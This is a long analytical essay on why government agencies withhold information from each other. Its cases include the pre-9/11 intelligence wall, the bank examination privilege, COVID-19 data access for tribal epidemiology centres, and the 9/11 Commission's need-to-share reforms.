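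Investigators and officials disagreed about how much the law was to blame. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the 9/11 Commission in April 2004 that the wall was the "single greatest structural cause" of the attacks, in testimony quoted in *Wall of Separation* (2004). He blamed the rules of 1995. Grewe replied that those rules did not govern the information about the two hijackers. The Federation of American Scientists, summarising Grewe's study, inferred that changing the law might not solve a problem the law had not caused. The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information*, however, reports that most experts thought statutory changes were essential.

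Grewe is more convincing about the two hijackers, because the study checks each rule against the information that officials withheld. But the court's resistance was real. Even after Congress loosened the primary-purpose test in October 2001, the FISA court rejected key parts of the department's reforms, and the department won them only on appeal. Grewe acknowledges that reform might not have been possible before the attacks.

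The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) puts more emphasis on ordinary weaknesses. It found individual failures, but also that the FBI had no effective programme of analysis and was poorly organised to share information with other agencies. The 9/11 Commission warned in *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) that important signals look obvious only after a disaster. In January 2000 the CIA knew that two al-Qaeda members might travel to the United States, but not that they would hijack a plane, which made inattention easier than it looks now.

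### When a crisis reverses the fear

Officials can also fear blame for withholding information. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, says national security officials go through "cycles of timidity and aggression". They usually worry that critics will accuse them of violating people's rights, but when an attack seems close they worry more about failing to stop it. Suppose a crisis creates a 1 percent chance that the officer in the example will lose his job for withholding the file. His expected loss from withholding it is now 1 point, while his expected loss from sharing it is still 0.8, so he shares it.

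Sales suggests this may be why the CIA began giving the FBI's intelligence analysts more information in the summer of 2001, when warnings of an attack were frequent. But the New York investigators learned almost nothing about the Malaysia meeting that June, and in August the FBI analyst excluded one of them from the search. A crisis can also lead to new restrictions. During the alarm at the end of 1999, the government urgently wanted more surveillance connected with bin Laden, whom prosecutors had already indicted. To keep the intelligence and criminal cases separate, OIPR and the FISA court barred criminal investigators from seeing the results of that surveillance without the court's permission.

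Byman reports that the United States shared much more intelligence with Ukraine and other European countries after Russia's invasion in 2022. An allied officer described good cooperation against Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping, but said it had been lacking before the crisis. Sharing that starts only in an emergency may come too late to help much. One official told Byman that key people might still be exchanging business cards when they should already be working together.

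## Confidentiality privileges and promises to those who supply information

An agency may withhold information to protect the people who supplied it, because it wants them to keep talking. Bank examiners depend on what bank managers admit, and intelligence agencies depend on what spies and foreign governments choose to tell them.

### What one leak costs

Suppose a regulator learns 10 points' worth of useful information a year from a bank that talks frankly, and 4 points' worth from a bank that answers only what it must. Another agency asks for the regulator's file on one bank. The file is worth 8 points to that agency, which will give the regulator help worth 2 points in return. The agency has a 10 percent chance of leaking the file. If it does, the bank will answer only what it must for five years, and the regulator will lose 6 points' worth of information a year, or 30 points in total.

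The risk of a leak therefore costs the regulator 3 points on average. That is more than it would gain, so it refuses, although the government as a whole would have come out 7 points ahead. The result changes if other banks hear of the leak and become guarded too:

| Banks that become guarded after a leak | Chance of a leak | Average cost of leaks | Result for the regulator | Result for the whole government |
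|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 3 | −1 | +7 |
| Five | 10% | 15 | −13 | −5 |
| Five | 1% | 1.5 | +0.5 | +8.5 |

In the last row, the other agency reads the file at the regulator's office and takes no copy, which makes a leak much less likely.

An agency's refusal to share information can serve the public as well as the agency. If banks stop providing information, the whole government loses it, whereas the president may lose nothing when one agency loses turf to another. Whether a refusal serves the public depends largely on how many suppliers would react to a leak. The agency holding the information is the best judge of that number, but it can exaggerate it if it wants to keep the file for some other reason.

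An agency that leaks a file it received from a bank regulator loses little itself, because the banks stop confiding in the regulator. The regulator can threaten to stop sharing information with the agency that leaked, but the threat works only if the regulator can find out which agency it was.

A recipient can also do damage without leaking anything, by using the information publicly in its own proceedings. In November 1938 the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering whether to suspend the registration of a company called Transamerica. The Treasury let the commission read the examiners' reports on the Bank of America, then agreed to let it use them publicly. The commission ordered a public hearing, according to the court's opinion in *Bank of America Nat. Trust & Sav. Ass'n v. Douglas* (1939), and what the bank had told its examiners could become evidence in a case about another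 company.

### The bank examination privilege

Banks have to let examiners in and show them records. Regulators also want managers to admit problems early and examiners to be blunt in reply. Since the 1990s, US federal courts have protected this exchange through the bank examination privilege, which generally keeps examiners' opinions and recommendations out of private lawsuits. Presnell on Privileges' *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (I)* (2022) reports that courts recognize the privilege because confidentiality encourages frankness and because publishing an examiner's criticism could start a bank run.

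The bank examination privilege covers an examiner's opinions wherever they appear, including in a bank's own emails about an examination, but it does not cover plain facts. If an examiner writes that 300 loan files lack proof of income and that the bank's lending is reckless, a court can order the regulator to hand over the statement about the files but normally not the judgment about the lending. Reports mix facts and opinions, so a judge may have to read them privately to separate the two.

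The bank examination privilege belongs to the regulator, not the bank, and a bank cannot claim it without the regulator's support. In one case, a bank faced a demand to give a judge 12 years of examination reports for private inspection. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told the bank's lawyers not to produce them. When another bank, Union Planters, gave examination documents to its opponents by mistake, the OCC objected on its own behalf.

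A court can override the privilege if a litigant shows "good cause", which depends partly on how relevant the documents are and whether other evidence could replace them. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has said that there may be no satisfactory substitute for an examination report, because examiners write at the time of the events and take no side in the later lawsuit. These qualities make a report useful to regulators, but they also make it easier for litigants to obtain.

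The leading case shows how an agency could lose the protection by sharing documents. Shareholders accused the managers of Fleet/Norstar, a banking group, of hiding how badly a property slump in New England had hurt it, and demanded examination reports from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. A trial judge ordered the agencies to hand over whatever they had already shown to Fleet/Norstar, remarking that he would have ruled differently if they had not shared the documents. Under that reasoning, a regulator that told a bank what was wrong with it would risk having to disclose the criticism to others. Writing for the appeals court in *Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency*, Ginsburg (1992) held that the judge should not have relied on the agencies' earlier disclosure to the bank. The agencies still had to produce the factual parts of their interview notes.

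No regulator can promise a bank complete secrecy. Epstein (2017), in *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, argues that this is because judges created the privilege and Congress never enacted it. Federal courts therefore apply it in cases about federal law but follow the state's own rules in cases about state law. A federal court in Kentucky decided that state law did not protect the FDIC's and the Federal Reserve's records on the bank Porter Bancorp. The agencies asked the court to reconsider, but the parties settled before it did.

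This uncertainty gives a regulator some reason to limit the number of copies. Any other agency that holds a copy can also be subpoenaed, and it may resist disclosure of the examiners' opinions less vigorously than the agency that employs them.

It is plausible that banks would withhold information without the privilege, but courts and regulators mostly argue this from common sense. State laws differ enough to allow a test. Delaware keeps its examination records strictly confidential, while Michigan's supreme court ruled in 1934 that state officials could testify about theirs. If secrecy matters as much as regulators believe, bankers should be franker with state examiners in Delaware than in Michigan. Epstein argues from court decisions that inconsistent rules erode confidence in the process, but this doesn't show that bankers tell examiners less.

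### Waiver and the statutes that prevent it

A bank can also lose its own legal privileges by sharing documents with a government agency. Suppose a bank's lawyer writes a memo warning that some of the bank's fees may be illegal. The bank can refuse to show the memo to customers who sue over the fees. But if it gives the memo to an agency, most federal appeals courts will treat the privilege as waived for everybody, so those customers could obtain the memo and use it against the bank. The law firm K&L Gates cites a 2012 decision that such a disclosure waives the privilege "as to the world at large".

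Congress has dealt with this risk in two statutes. Under Section 1828(x) of Title 12 of the US Code, a bank that submits information to a banking regulator in the course of supervision keeps whatever privilege it had against everyone else. Section 1821(t) lets the agencies it lists share privileged information with one another, or with any other federal agency, without waiving the privilege. The bank can therefore give the memo to the OCC, and the OCC can give it to the FDIC, without the customers gaining any right to it.

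Both rules are narrow. As Epstein points out, section 1828(x) preserves a privilege but cannot create one, so an ordinary sales report does not become secret because an examiner has read it. The section also does not protect the bank from the regulator, which now knows about the fees. Section 1821(t) lets agencies share information but does not require them to. But a listed agency cannot justify refusing another federal agency by citing fear of waiver, because Congress has already dealt with that risk.

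Sometimes a legal opinion is enough to settle whether an agency may share information. In 1982 the OCC was unsure whether a financial privacy law let it give the FDIC its examination reports on a failed national bank that the FDIC was winding up. The Justice Department's *Information Sharing Between Supervisory Agencies Under the Right to Financial Privacy Act* (1982) concluded that the law allowed it. Sales recommends much the same kind of advance ruling for intelligence agencies.

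### The gap that Congress closed in 2012

The Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which in July 2011 began checking whether banks with more than $10 billion in assets obeyed consumer law. Congress had not added the new agency to the lists in sections 1821(t) and 1828(x), so a bank could safely give its lawyer's memo to the OCC, but perhaps not to the CFPB. According to *House Panel Approves Legislation* (2012), a post on Jim Hamilton's blog, CFPB director Richard Cordray testified that the omission was an oversight.

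The gap mattered because banks sometimes have lawyers check whether they are obeying consumer law, and the CFPB wanted to see the results. In January 2012 it announced that a bank would not waive any privilege by complying with its requests, because the bank had no choice. The law firm Lathrop GPM thought this looked like an unauthorised amendment of the statute. In June the CFPB adopted a formal rule that said the same. The CFPB's *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012) reports that most of the 26 comment letters supported the rule, but several urged the agency to wait for Congress. Critics still doubted that an agency could settle the matter by itself.

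Congress's *Public Law 112–215* (2012) ended the argument that December by inserting the CFPB's name into both sections. Consumer Finance Monitor's *House Passes Partial Legislative Fix for CFPB Privilege Waiver Issue* (2012) had called the bill a partial fix, and the CFPB's own rule went further by also covering sharing with state agencies. Congress's *Examination and Supervisory Privilege Parity Act of 2014* (2014) later extended the protection to information from nonbank companies and added the state agencies that license them.

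The episode is good evidence that a narrow change in the law can remove a specific incentive to withhold information. Banks had said they feared that giving privileged material to the CFPB would waive the privilege, and the CFPB had worried that some banks might use this risk as an excuse to hamper its examinations. Congress changed the wording that caused the fear, and after December 2012 neither a bank nor the CFPB could easily cite the gap as a reason to hold back.

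It is weaker evidence that agencies then shared more information with each other. The CFPB's policy was not to routinely share confidential examination material with agencies that do not supervise banks, and to give it to law enforcement agencies only in very limited circumstances. Its presumption against sharing privileged material was even stronger. The repair may also have made regulators more willing to ask for such material. *Privilege Protection and the CFPB* (Presnell on Privileges, 2013) warned of a "culture of waiver", in which companies would confide less in their lawyers because a regulator might later read the advice.

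### Originator control and foreign services

Preventing waiver keeps documents away from litigants, but it does not stop a recipient from passing them to other agencies. To control this, holders use originator control, which requires their consent for each new recipient. If the agency in the first example gives the file to two more agencies, each with its own 10 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak rises to 27 percent. The regulator would also have more trouble working out who was to blame. The consent requirement keeps the risk at a level the regulator has agreed to.

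The CFPB imposes the same condition on privileged information. The material remains the CFPB's property after it is shared with another agency, and the recipient may not disclose it further without the CFPB's consent.

Critics object most to the idea that an agency owns the intelligence it collects. *Information Sharing*, a chapter in the 2005 report of a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, argues that originator control wrongly implies such ownership. Lee Hamilton of the 9/11 Commission similarly objected to treating information as an agency's property. The 2005 commission wanted the director of national intelligence to decide who could see intelligence, and wanted any agency that withheld something to prove that doing so was clearly in the national interest.

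Letting a director decide who reads intelligence reports would make it harder for an agency to hoard information, but it would also weaken the promise that an agency acting in good faith makes to its source. A spy who trusts a particular case officer may not be reassured to hear that a distant director will control access. The commission accepted that agencies would often be right to limit access, but it objected to letting the agencies that collect information decide, since they tend to undervalue sharing.

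Foreign intelligence services usually supply information on a similar condition, often called the third-party rule, that the recipient not pass it on without their consent. The FBI may therefore have to keep MI5's reports from other American agencies. Congress cannot solve this problem as it solved the CFPB's, because a foreign service is not worried about losing a privilege in an American court, and no American law can make it continue to supply reports. The FBI can, however, ask for consent, and an agency that cites the rule without having asked has not shown that the foreign service is preventing it from sharing.

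Foreign partners can also make American agencies wary of one another. The commission found that the National Security Agency let intelligence officers from trusted countries use its networks, while the CIA refused to share information about its human sources with any foreigner. The CIA therefore had a reason to keep that information off a network it shared with the NSA.

### Infrastructure data: two readings

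In May 2008 President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to adopt common labels for sensitive but unclassified information, showing who could see a document and how to store it. Two years earlier, auditors had found that agencies used their own labels inconsistently, and more than half of the agencies reported difficulty sharing such information. The order kept the old rules for information about the screening of air passengers and cargo, weaknesses at chemical plants, the security of nuclear materials, and critical infrastructure such as railways.

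Sales suspects that the Department of Homeland Security lobbied for these exemptions because it wanted a monopoly on the information. If no other agency knows where chemical plants are vulnerable, only the department can advise the president about those vulnerabilities.

The exemptions may instead have protected the suppliers of information. Sales notes that private firms usually gave the department this information voluntarily. A railway that describes its weakest bridge trusts the government with information that a saboteur, a competitor or an injured passenger's lawyer would want. A firm that volunteers its secrets, as AI companies sometimes do for government testers, can stop if it loses that trust. The department may have been unwilling to replace rules that firms already knew with new ones they had no reason to trust.

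The view that confidentiality keeps people willing to supply information fits the critical-infrastructure data best, because firms chose whether to submit it. It fits the chemical data less well, because federal rules at the time required high-risk plants to report their vulnerabilities, although the plants could have become less candid.

The monopoly reading does not fit the nuclear data well. Sales writes that the Department of Homeland Security controlled all four kinds of information, but the nuclear rules that the article cites are those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A department seeking a monopoly for itself would have had little reason to win an exemption for another agency's information. Sales also offers no direct evidence of lobbying, only the judgement that it is the most likely explanation. Letters from firms asking for the exemptions would support the protective reading,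 while refusals to show the data to agencies that had agreed to guard it would support the monopoly reading.

### Telling a needed privilege from a pretext

An agency that really fears a leak should welcome arrangements that make one less likely. In the bank example, having the other agency read the file on the regulator's premises turned a loss into a small gain. *Information Sharing* describes electronic versions of the same idea. A holder can restrict a document to named people, check their identities and record who opens it. It can also publish a catalogue entry, so that others learn that the information exists and whom to ask for it. An agency that rejects all of these probably has some other motive, although the commission conceded that even a catalogue entry can occasionally reveal too much.

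An agency's willingness to redact is another useful test of whether privilege is its real reason for withholding a document, especially where the privilege covers only part of it. A regulator worried about revealing its examiners' opinions can black them out and send the facts. The Office of Thrift Supervision did nearly the reverse at Washington Mutual, where it offered the FDIC its own working papers but not the bank's loan files.

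It also helps to ask who supplied the information and whether they object to sharing it. As far as we know from the story, nobody had given the department its list of skills for staff attorneys in confidence, so the official who refused to send it had no source to protect.

OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) describes confidentiality as necessary for candid exchanges between banks and the agency. Yet a rule that the OCC proposed in August 2026 would let a bank show some confidential examination material to its affiliates, and to up to two possible merger partners, without the OCC's approval, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). Under the same proposal, a bank would have to give the OCC 15 days' notice before showing such material to the FDIC or the Federal Reserve, or 30 days' notice for other agencies,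 and the OCC could object.

A bank that offers the material to another regulator has consented, so protecting the bank cannot explain the OCC's power to object. The OCC might be protecting its examiners, who may write less bluntly if they expect another agency to check their work. It might also want to stop banks from playing regulators off against each other, or to protect its own authority. Its stated reasons for objecting would help show which.

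The FDIC's June 2026 proposal lists questions for officials to consider before releasing confidential information that the standard exceptions do not cover. They include how the recipient intends to use it, whether the recipient could get it elsewhere, and whether releasing it would harm the FDIC's work. An official who has to answer these questions about a particular document will find it harder to refuse just because the document is confidential. But the FDIC would still decide whether to release information it holds, whereas the 2005 commission wanted someone other than the holder to decide.

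## Mistrust of the recipient: evidence from COVID-19

Even when the law is clear and no source needs protecting, an agency may refuse to share information because it distrusts the agency asking. The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful case for studying this mistrust because health agencies compete less openly than the FBI and the CIA do, and they all wanted fewer people to fall ill.

### Three doubts about a recipient

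Suppose a county asks a state health department for a list of everyone infected in an outbreak. The state may doubt that the county can protect the list, because a clerk could leave it on an unlocked laptop. It may doubt that the county will interpret the list correctly. If the state has just doubled its testing, the county might mistake the extra positive tests for a rise in infections and close its schools. Or the state may fear that the county will use the list against the state, perhaps by telling a newspaper that the state knew of the outbreak two weeks before it warned anyone.

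Venona was apparently kept from the CIA because of doubts that the agency would protect the information. The FDIC may have been denied access to Washington Mutual's loan files partly because of a fear of exposure.

Each doubt needs a different remedy. A state that worries about leaks can let the county read the list at the state's office. A state that worries about misreading can send an epidemiologist to explain the figures. Neither step helps a state that fears the newspaper story, because the county would learn about the two weeks either way.

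Officials who fear that another agency might embarrass them also have a reason to hide it, because telling the agency that its computers are insecure is easier than admitting the fear. Security is therefore probably the real concern less often than officials' letters suggest.

### Trust in two New York projects

*Knowledge sharing in cross-boundary information system development in the public sector* (Pardo, Cresswell and colleagues, 2006) compared two projects in New York State. In both, a state office needed other officials to explain how they worked so that it could design a shared computer system.

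The state comptroller's office wanted to replace the accounting system that every state agency used. Staff from those agencies came to 13 workshops and spoke openly. Many had known the comptroller's staff for years. They also knew that if they stayed away, they would have to use a system designed by others.

The Office of Real Property Services had the harder task of getting local assessors, who value land and buildings for taxation in more than 900 municipalities, to update their valuations every year with statistical models. The office and the assessors had a long history of conflict, and many assessors suspected that the plan was a "back-door" route to a county takeover of their work. Some hid their problems because they feared looking incompetent. Others thought the office would limit their role if they admitted that the programme confused them. A department that had drawn up a poor list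 of skills for staff attorneys might withhold it out of similar fears, though nothing in that story suggests this.

The assessors had some reason for their mistrust. At one meeting they explained that local tax calendars conflicted, which would undermine a single statewide model. Everyone agreed that the conflicts existed, but the results then went into the facilitator's files, where they were unlikely to be used again. Some assessors had already taken detailed complaints to the office's leaders without getting a satisfactory answer.

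Pardo and colleagues conclude that trust both encourages sharing directly and changes how people see the risks and rewards. The assessors, for instance, discounted the money the state offered for taking part and expected to bear the costs alone.

Two cases cannot show how much of the difference was due to trust. The accounting staff trusted the comptroller more, but they also had more to gain and less to lose. Even assessors who trusted the state office completely would have faced extra work and a threat to their independence.

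### When an agency's mission is at stake

A 2022 study of California water agencies by An and Tang found that trust mattered much less. In 2014 the state ordered local bodies to form groundwater agencies by 2017. Each body could form one alone, join with a few neighbours or join a single agency for the whole groundwater basin. The study examined 107 of these choices.

General local governments were more likely to join a basin-wide agency than single-purpose bodies, bodies whose main users had concentrated interests in groundwater, or bodies with rigid, cautious cultures. Once An and Tang accounted for these differences, earlier trust and collaboration did not help explain the choice. For example, a water district that serves farmers might trust the nearby cities and still expect them to outvote it on how much water farmers could pump.

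The California bodies were deciding whether to give up control, which is a bigger step than sharing their well records, so the study does not contradict Pardo and colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that trust helps most when a holder worries that the recipient will be careless, and less when the recipient has different goals and would gain power over the holder's work. If so, friendlier meetings might not have won over the New York assessors, who feared for their independence, though Pardo and colleagues think that years of building trust might have made a difference.

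### The tribal epidemiology centres

Twelve tribal epidemiology centres track disease and advise on public health for American Indian and Alaska Native communities across the United States. They are small, with between two and 13 epidemiologists each in 2021. Tribal and urban Indian organisations house them. Part of their funding comes from two federal agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Indian Health Service, which runs hospitals and clinics.

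Both agencies belong to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In 2010 Congress required HHS to give the centres access to its health data. Congress also made the centres public health authorities under federal privacy law, so they could receive patients' records for purposes such as controlling disease.

*Tribal Epidemiology Centers* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, draws on interviews with officials at all 12 centres. By November 2021, ten centres had the CDC's data on COVID-19 cases, and six had its vaccination data. The two centres without case data had not formally requested it. One had better data from its states, and the other said it had been waiting since April 2020 for the CDC to clarify its security requirements. However, the CDC said it had sent all 12 centres the same information.

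These figures do not show how late the data arrived. In May 2020, when American Indians and Alaska Natives were catching the virus at several times the rate of white Americans, one centre asked the CDC for case data. CDC officials wrongly replied that the centre had no authority to receive protected health information, and the CDC later acknowledged a significant miscommunication. The centre got access in late June, nearly six weeks after it asked. Vaccination data took longer. One centre asked the Indian Health Service for it in January 2021 and another asked the CDC in April, but no centre received the CDC's data until August.

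#### Why the agencies said no

The agencies gave different reasons for refusing or diverting different requests:

| Data requested | Agency's response | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases (CDC) | The centre has no authority to receive them | Ignorance of the law |
| COVID-19 vaccinations (Indian Health Service) | The centre should file a Freedom of Information Act request, as any member of the public can | Ignorance of the law, or no procedure |
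| Detailed records of infectious diseases such as tuberculosis (CDC) | The CDC has no system for sharing them outside the agency | Technology |
| Individual records of sexually transmitted diseases (CDC) | Guidelines allow release only to the Indian Health Service | An agency rule |
| Diagnoses and treatment for substance use (Indian Health Service) | Federal confidentiality rules require their removal | Partly the law |

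The law on substance use restricted what the Indian Health Service could send, but it did not justify sending no data at all. Officials there said they could legally provide some figures, probably as totals for a state or region. By November 2021 they had not done so, and some centres said this limited how much they could help tribal leaders facing the opioid epidemic.

The rule on sexually transmitted diseases comes closest to showing mistrust, because it named one acceptable recipient and excluded everyone else, however well they protected their files. But the CDC offered less detailed figures instead, as an agency sincerely worried about exposing patients would.

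Officials at seven centres said that some federal staff did not recognise that the law required HHS to give the centres data. Officials at five said that the CDC or the Indian Health Service had told them to apply as outside researchers or under the Freedom of Information Act. The agencies were not refusing outright, but a centre that followed these instructions would have been requesting, as an outsider, data that Congress had told HHS to provide.

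Neither agency had written guidance on how to request data or on how staff should respond. Officials at six centres called the process unclear and inconsistent. Centres did not know whom to ask, what to put in a request or when to expect an answer. Three of the four regional Indian Health Service offices GAO spoke to had no policy on sharing data with the centres.

Without rules, personal relationships mattered more. Officials at six centres said their access depended partly on building strong relationships with federal staff. Such trust helps, but it disappears when one of the officials changes jobs, and a centre with a legal right to data should not need it.

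The two agencies thought written guidance was unnecessary because the centres rarely asked for data. But seven centres had stopped making new requests, in some cases because earlier ones had gone badly. A delay can work like one of Downs's "quasi-prices", discouraging requests until the holder concludes that nobody wants the information.

Some delays lasted years. In August 2018 a centre asked the Indian Health Service for data, and an official told it not to apply in writing until a study using similar data was finished. The centre applied a year later, spent 18 months asking for updates and signed an agreement in March 2021. The official may have been protecting the study, which would be closer to defending turf than to mistrust, but GAO does not give a motive. Another centre signed an agreement in December 2012 and received its first data in September 2020. The Indian Health Service said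 the centre had not asked for data until December 2019, while the centre said it had been in touch throughout.

### How much of this was mistrust?

GAO blamed missing policies and procedures, not suspicion of the centres. The May 2020 case supports this view, because CDC officials started looking for a way to send the data once they understood their mistake. If they had privately doubted the centre's competence, they could easily have found another reason to refuse.

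Schmit, O'Connell and colleagues (2025), in *Dying in Darkness*, put more weight on attitudes. They accept that some laws do bar sharing. A Montana statute, for example, lists the public health bodies that may receive the state's health records and leaves out tribes. But laws often barely address sharing between governments, so relatively junior officials decide. Schmit and colleagues argue that fear of risk, personal judgement, paternalism or racism may guide these officials.

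Their argument is mainly ethical, and they do not measure how common each motive is. Two of them, Meghan Curry O'Connell and Sarah Shewbrooks, work for the Great Plains tribal health board and its epidemiology centre, so they know the problem first-hand but also represent a recipient that wants the data.

Schmit and colleagues also criticise the practice of hiding small numbers so that nobody can identify a patient. Suppose a state hides any count below five, and in each of six counties, four Native residents and 40 other residents have syphilis. The state's table would show 240 cases among other residents and none among Native residents, although there were 24. The rule applies to everyone but mostly hides cases in small populations. It makes sense on a public website, but applying it to a centre that may lawfully receive patients' names treats the centre like any member of the public.

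State health departments seem to have similar habits. *Syndromic Surveillance in Tribal Health*, an article on three of the centres, says that the departments emphasise security heavily because they have long been the main gatekeepers of health data. It adds that most have not fully recognised their legal obligation to share it.

The experience of the Northwest Tribal Epidemiology Center suggests that agreements made in advance matter a great deal. Before the pandemic, the centre had signed an agreement with Washington and Oregon that gave it almost immediate data on visits to emergency rooms and other health facilities. KFF Health News' *Native American Public Health Officials Are Stuck in Data Blind Spot* reports that it waited seven months for the CDC's COVID-19 case data and about nine months for federal vaccination data. Doubts about the centre's competence cannot easily explain the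 difference, since the same centre was the recipient in each case. However, the two states may have signed the agreement because they already trusted the centre.

Other centres had to replace the missing data themselves. Early in the pandemic, staff at the Great Plains centre recorded cases and deaths by hand for 311 counties in four states. Shewbrooks estimates that this kind of work took more than a year of staff time.

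Prompt access would have solved only part of the problem. Eight of the ten centres with the CDC's case data told GAO they could not use it because it was incomplete or inaccurate. In July 2020 about 64 percent of the cases reported to the CDC lacked information on race and ethnicity. States send this information voluntarily, so the CDC did not always have it to share.

#### Tribes' doubts about the centres

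The centres serve tribes but are separate from tribal governments. When HHS consulted tribal leaders on a new policy in October 2022, a few tribes objected that centres could receive their members' health information without the tribe's consent. They cited GAO's finding that three centres had patient data with some identifying details. Other leaders said that giving data to a centre was the same as giving it to the tribes, because tribes had delegated the work.

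A federal official who hesitates to send patients' names to a centre may therefore be respecting the wishes of some of the people concerned. But the official could ask the tribe for consent, just as the FBI can ask a foreign service.

Tribes sometimes withhold information too. CDC's *Tribal Listening Session on Facilitating Data Sharing* (2026) reports that they may decline data-sharing agreements with states if the privacy protections are too weak for small populations, or if a state does not recognise their sovereignty. Some of this reluctance may be retaliation, since players in laboratory games also held back information from partners who had shared little, but participants in the listening session spoke mainly of privacy, sovereignty and strained relationships.

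### What changed after the audit

In March 2022, GAO recommended that HHS write a policy stating which data the centres could have, and that the CDC and the Indian Health Service each write guidance for the centres and procedures for their own staff. HHS accepted all five recommendations, and GAO now lists them as implemented. The CDC issued its documents in December 2022 and the Indian Health Service in January 2024. HHS had expected to finish its policy in spring 2023 but issued it in December 2024, and gave its agencies another year to write detailed rules.

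CDC's *Tribal Epidemiology Center Data Access Guidance* (2026) now requires the agency to acknowledge a request within 15 business days and decide on it within 90 days, or within 15 days in an emergency. If the agency refuses, it must give a written reason. The centre that asked for case data in May 2020 would now be entitled to a decision in about two weeks, although the data itself could take longer. The 2022 procedures called for a faster acknowledgement, within 24 business hours.

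These rules deal well with ignorance of the law. They state that the centres are public health authorities and should, as far as possible, have the same access as others, so an official can no longer easily turn a centre away and tell it to apply as a researcher.

The CDC's terms for sharing data leave more room for doubts about the recipient than the federal privacy rules that hospitals follow. The CDC will refuse data to anyone who cannot meet its security standards, which is reasonable if it explains those standards promptly. Under the federal privacy rules, a hospital may accept the word of a public health authority, such as the CDC, that it is asking for no more than it needs. Most CDC programmes fall outside those rules and will consider the scope of each request themselves.

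GAO closed its recommendations because the agencies had written the documents it asked for. This does not show that the centres now get data sooner. Records of how long the centres wait for data and how often the agencies refuse to provide it would be better evidence.

The federal rules also do not govern what states do with their own data. The National Indian Health Board (NIHB, 2026) asked state health departments about syndromic surveillance, which uses patients' symptoms and visits to spot outbreaks early. Of the 39 departments that responded, 32 did not share this data with tribes or their epidemiology centres. Of six states that did share, five gave the centres individual records or direct access to the system, but only two shared data with tribes themselves.

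### The COVID-19 data the CDC did not publish

The CDC also kept much of its COVID-19 data from the public. In February 2022 the New York Times reporter Apoorva Mandavilli found that the agency had published only a small fraction of what it had collected. For more than a year it had gathered figures on hospital patients by age, race and vaccination status but had released few. It had only just begun to publish wastewater data on the virus, which can reveal a new wave of infections early. Such data could have helped state and local officials direct tests and other resources to the places and people most at risk.

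In *CDC Isn't Publishing Large Portions of the COVID-19 Data It Collects*, Mandavilli reports that CDC spokeswoman Kristen Nordlund gave three reasons for withholding the data: it was "not yet ready for prime time", people might misinterpret it, and the figures on vaccinated patients covered only 10 percent of the population. The last reason is weak, because the CDC had tracked influenza for years with samples of the same size. Another official blamed outdated computer systems. Several divisions also had to approve important publications, and the agency had to alert HHS and the White House.

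The fear of misinterpretation was realistic. In the summer of 2021, three-quarters of the people infected in an outbreak in Massachusetts had been vaccinated, and many people wrongly concluded that the vaccine did not work. Suppose 900 of a town's 1,000 residents have had a vaccine that cuts the risk of infection from 30 percent to 10 percent. The virus infects 90 vaccinated people and 30 of the 100 unvaccinated. Three-quarters of the infected are vaccinated, even though the vaccine cut the risk of infection by two-thirds.

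Critics replied that the CDC should have explained this in advance. Jessica Malaty Rivera, who had worked on an independent project to compile pandemic data, argued that gaps in the data make misreading more likely. The Columbia Journalism Review agreed, and noted that right-wing commentators were already citing the missing figures as proof that the CDC was hiding something. This is a good argument for publishing with an explanation, but it does not show that the explanation would have reached everyone who saw the raw number.

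It is less clear that the CDC mistrusted other agencies. It worried mainly about how the public would interpret the figures, and Mandavilli reports that it often gave data to states before publishing it. Nordlund said that the CDC's state partners had access to the wastewater data while the agency was preparing its website. States that received data early could act on it before publication.

Some people who needed the data for official decisions still did not get it. When the CDC published its first major figures on how well booster shots worked in adults under 65, it left out those aged 18 to 49, the group least likely to benefit. The outside experts who advised federal health agencies on boosters had to rely on figures from Israel, which defined severe disease differently.

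## From need-to-know to need-to-share: the reforms after 9/11 and their limits

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government tried to change how all its intelligence agencies shared information with one another. These agencies worked on the principle of need-to-know, under which an official could read a secret only if she had a security clearance and needed that particular information for her duties. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, wanted to replace this with a principle it called need-to-share, under which agencies would share information unless they had a reason to withhold it.

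### What the Commission blamed

The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?*, the chapter of its 2004 report on reorganising the government, attributes withholding largely to officials' incentives. Officials risked "criminal, civil, and internal administrative sanctions" for sharing information and could expect few rewards, whereas "there are no punishments for not sharing information". They also faced no penalty for classifying too much, although excessive secrecy was expensive.

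The Commission also thought that the holders of information could not be expected to know in advance who could use it, as need-to-know requires. In January 2000 the NSA had information that would have helped identify one of the future hijackers, but someone had to ask for it and nobody did. Such judgements are especially hard in counterterrorism. Analysts may have to combine a visa application, a flight manifest and a telephone call, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the agency that holds one of these may have no reason to think it matters.

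Besides the problem of incentives, the Commission found that nobody managed a case from beginning to end, with the power to draw on every agency's files, assign tasks and check that they were done. It considered this the underlying problem, and wrote that complaints about "information sharing" described "the symptoms, not the disease". Agencies could share everything they had and still leave nobody responsible for acting on it.

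### What it proposed

The Commission's most original proposal was that analysts should separate information from the sources and methods behind it when they first create a report. Suppose a spy in a foreign embassy tells the CIA that a suspect will fly to Bangkok on 8 January. The version for wide distribution would give the suspect's name, the city and the date, without mentioning the spy or the embassy. A border official could check the name against passenger lists. If it matched, she could ask for more detail and would receive it if the network's rules allowed.

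This changes the incentive for the intelligence officer who kept his file because sharing it gave him a 20 percent chance of gaining 1 point and a 1 percent chance of losing 100. If the shorter version doesn't expose a spy, he might lose only 10 points from a leak. He would then gain 0.1 points on average by sharing it (0.2 × 1 − 0.01 × 10), even without a bonus or immunity.

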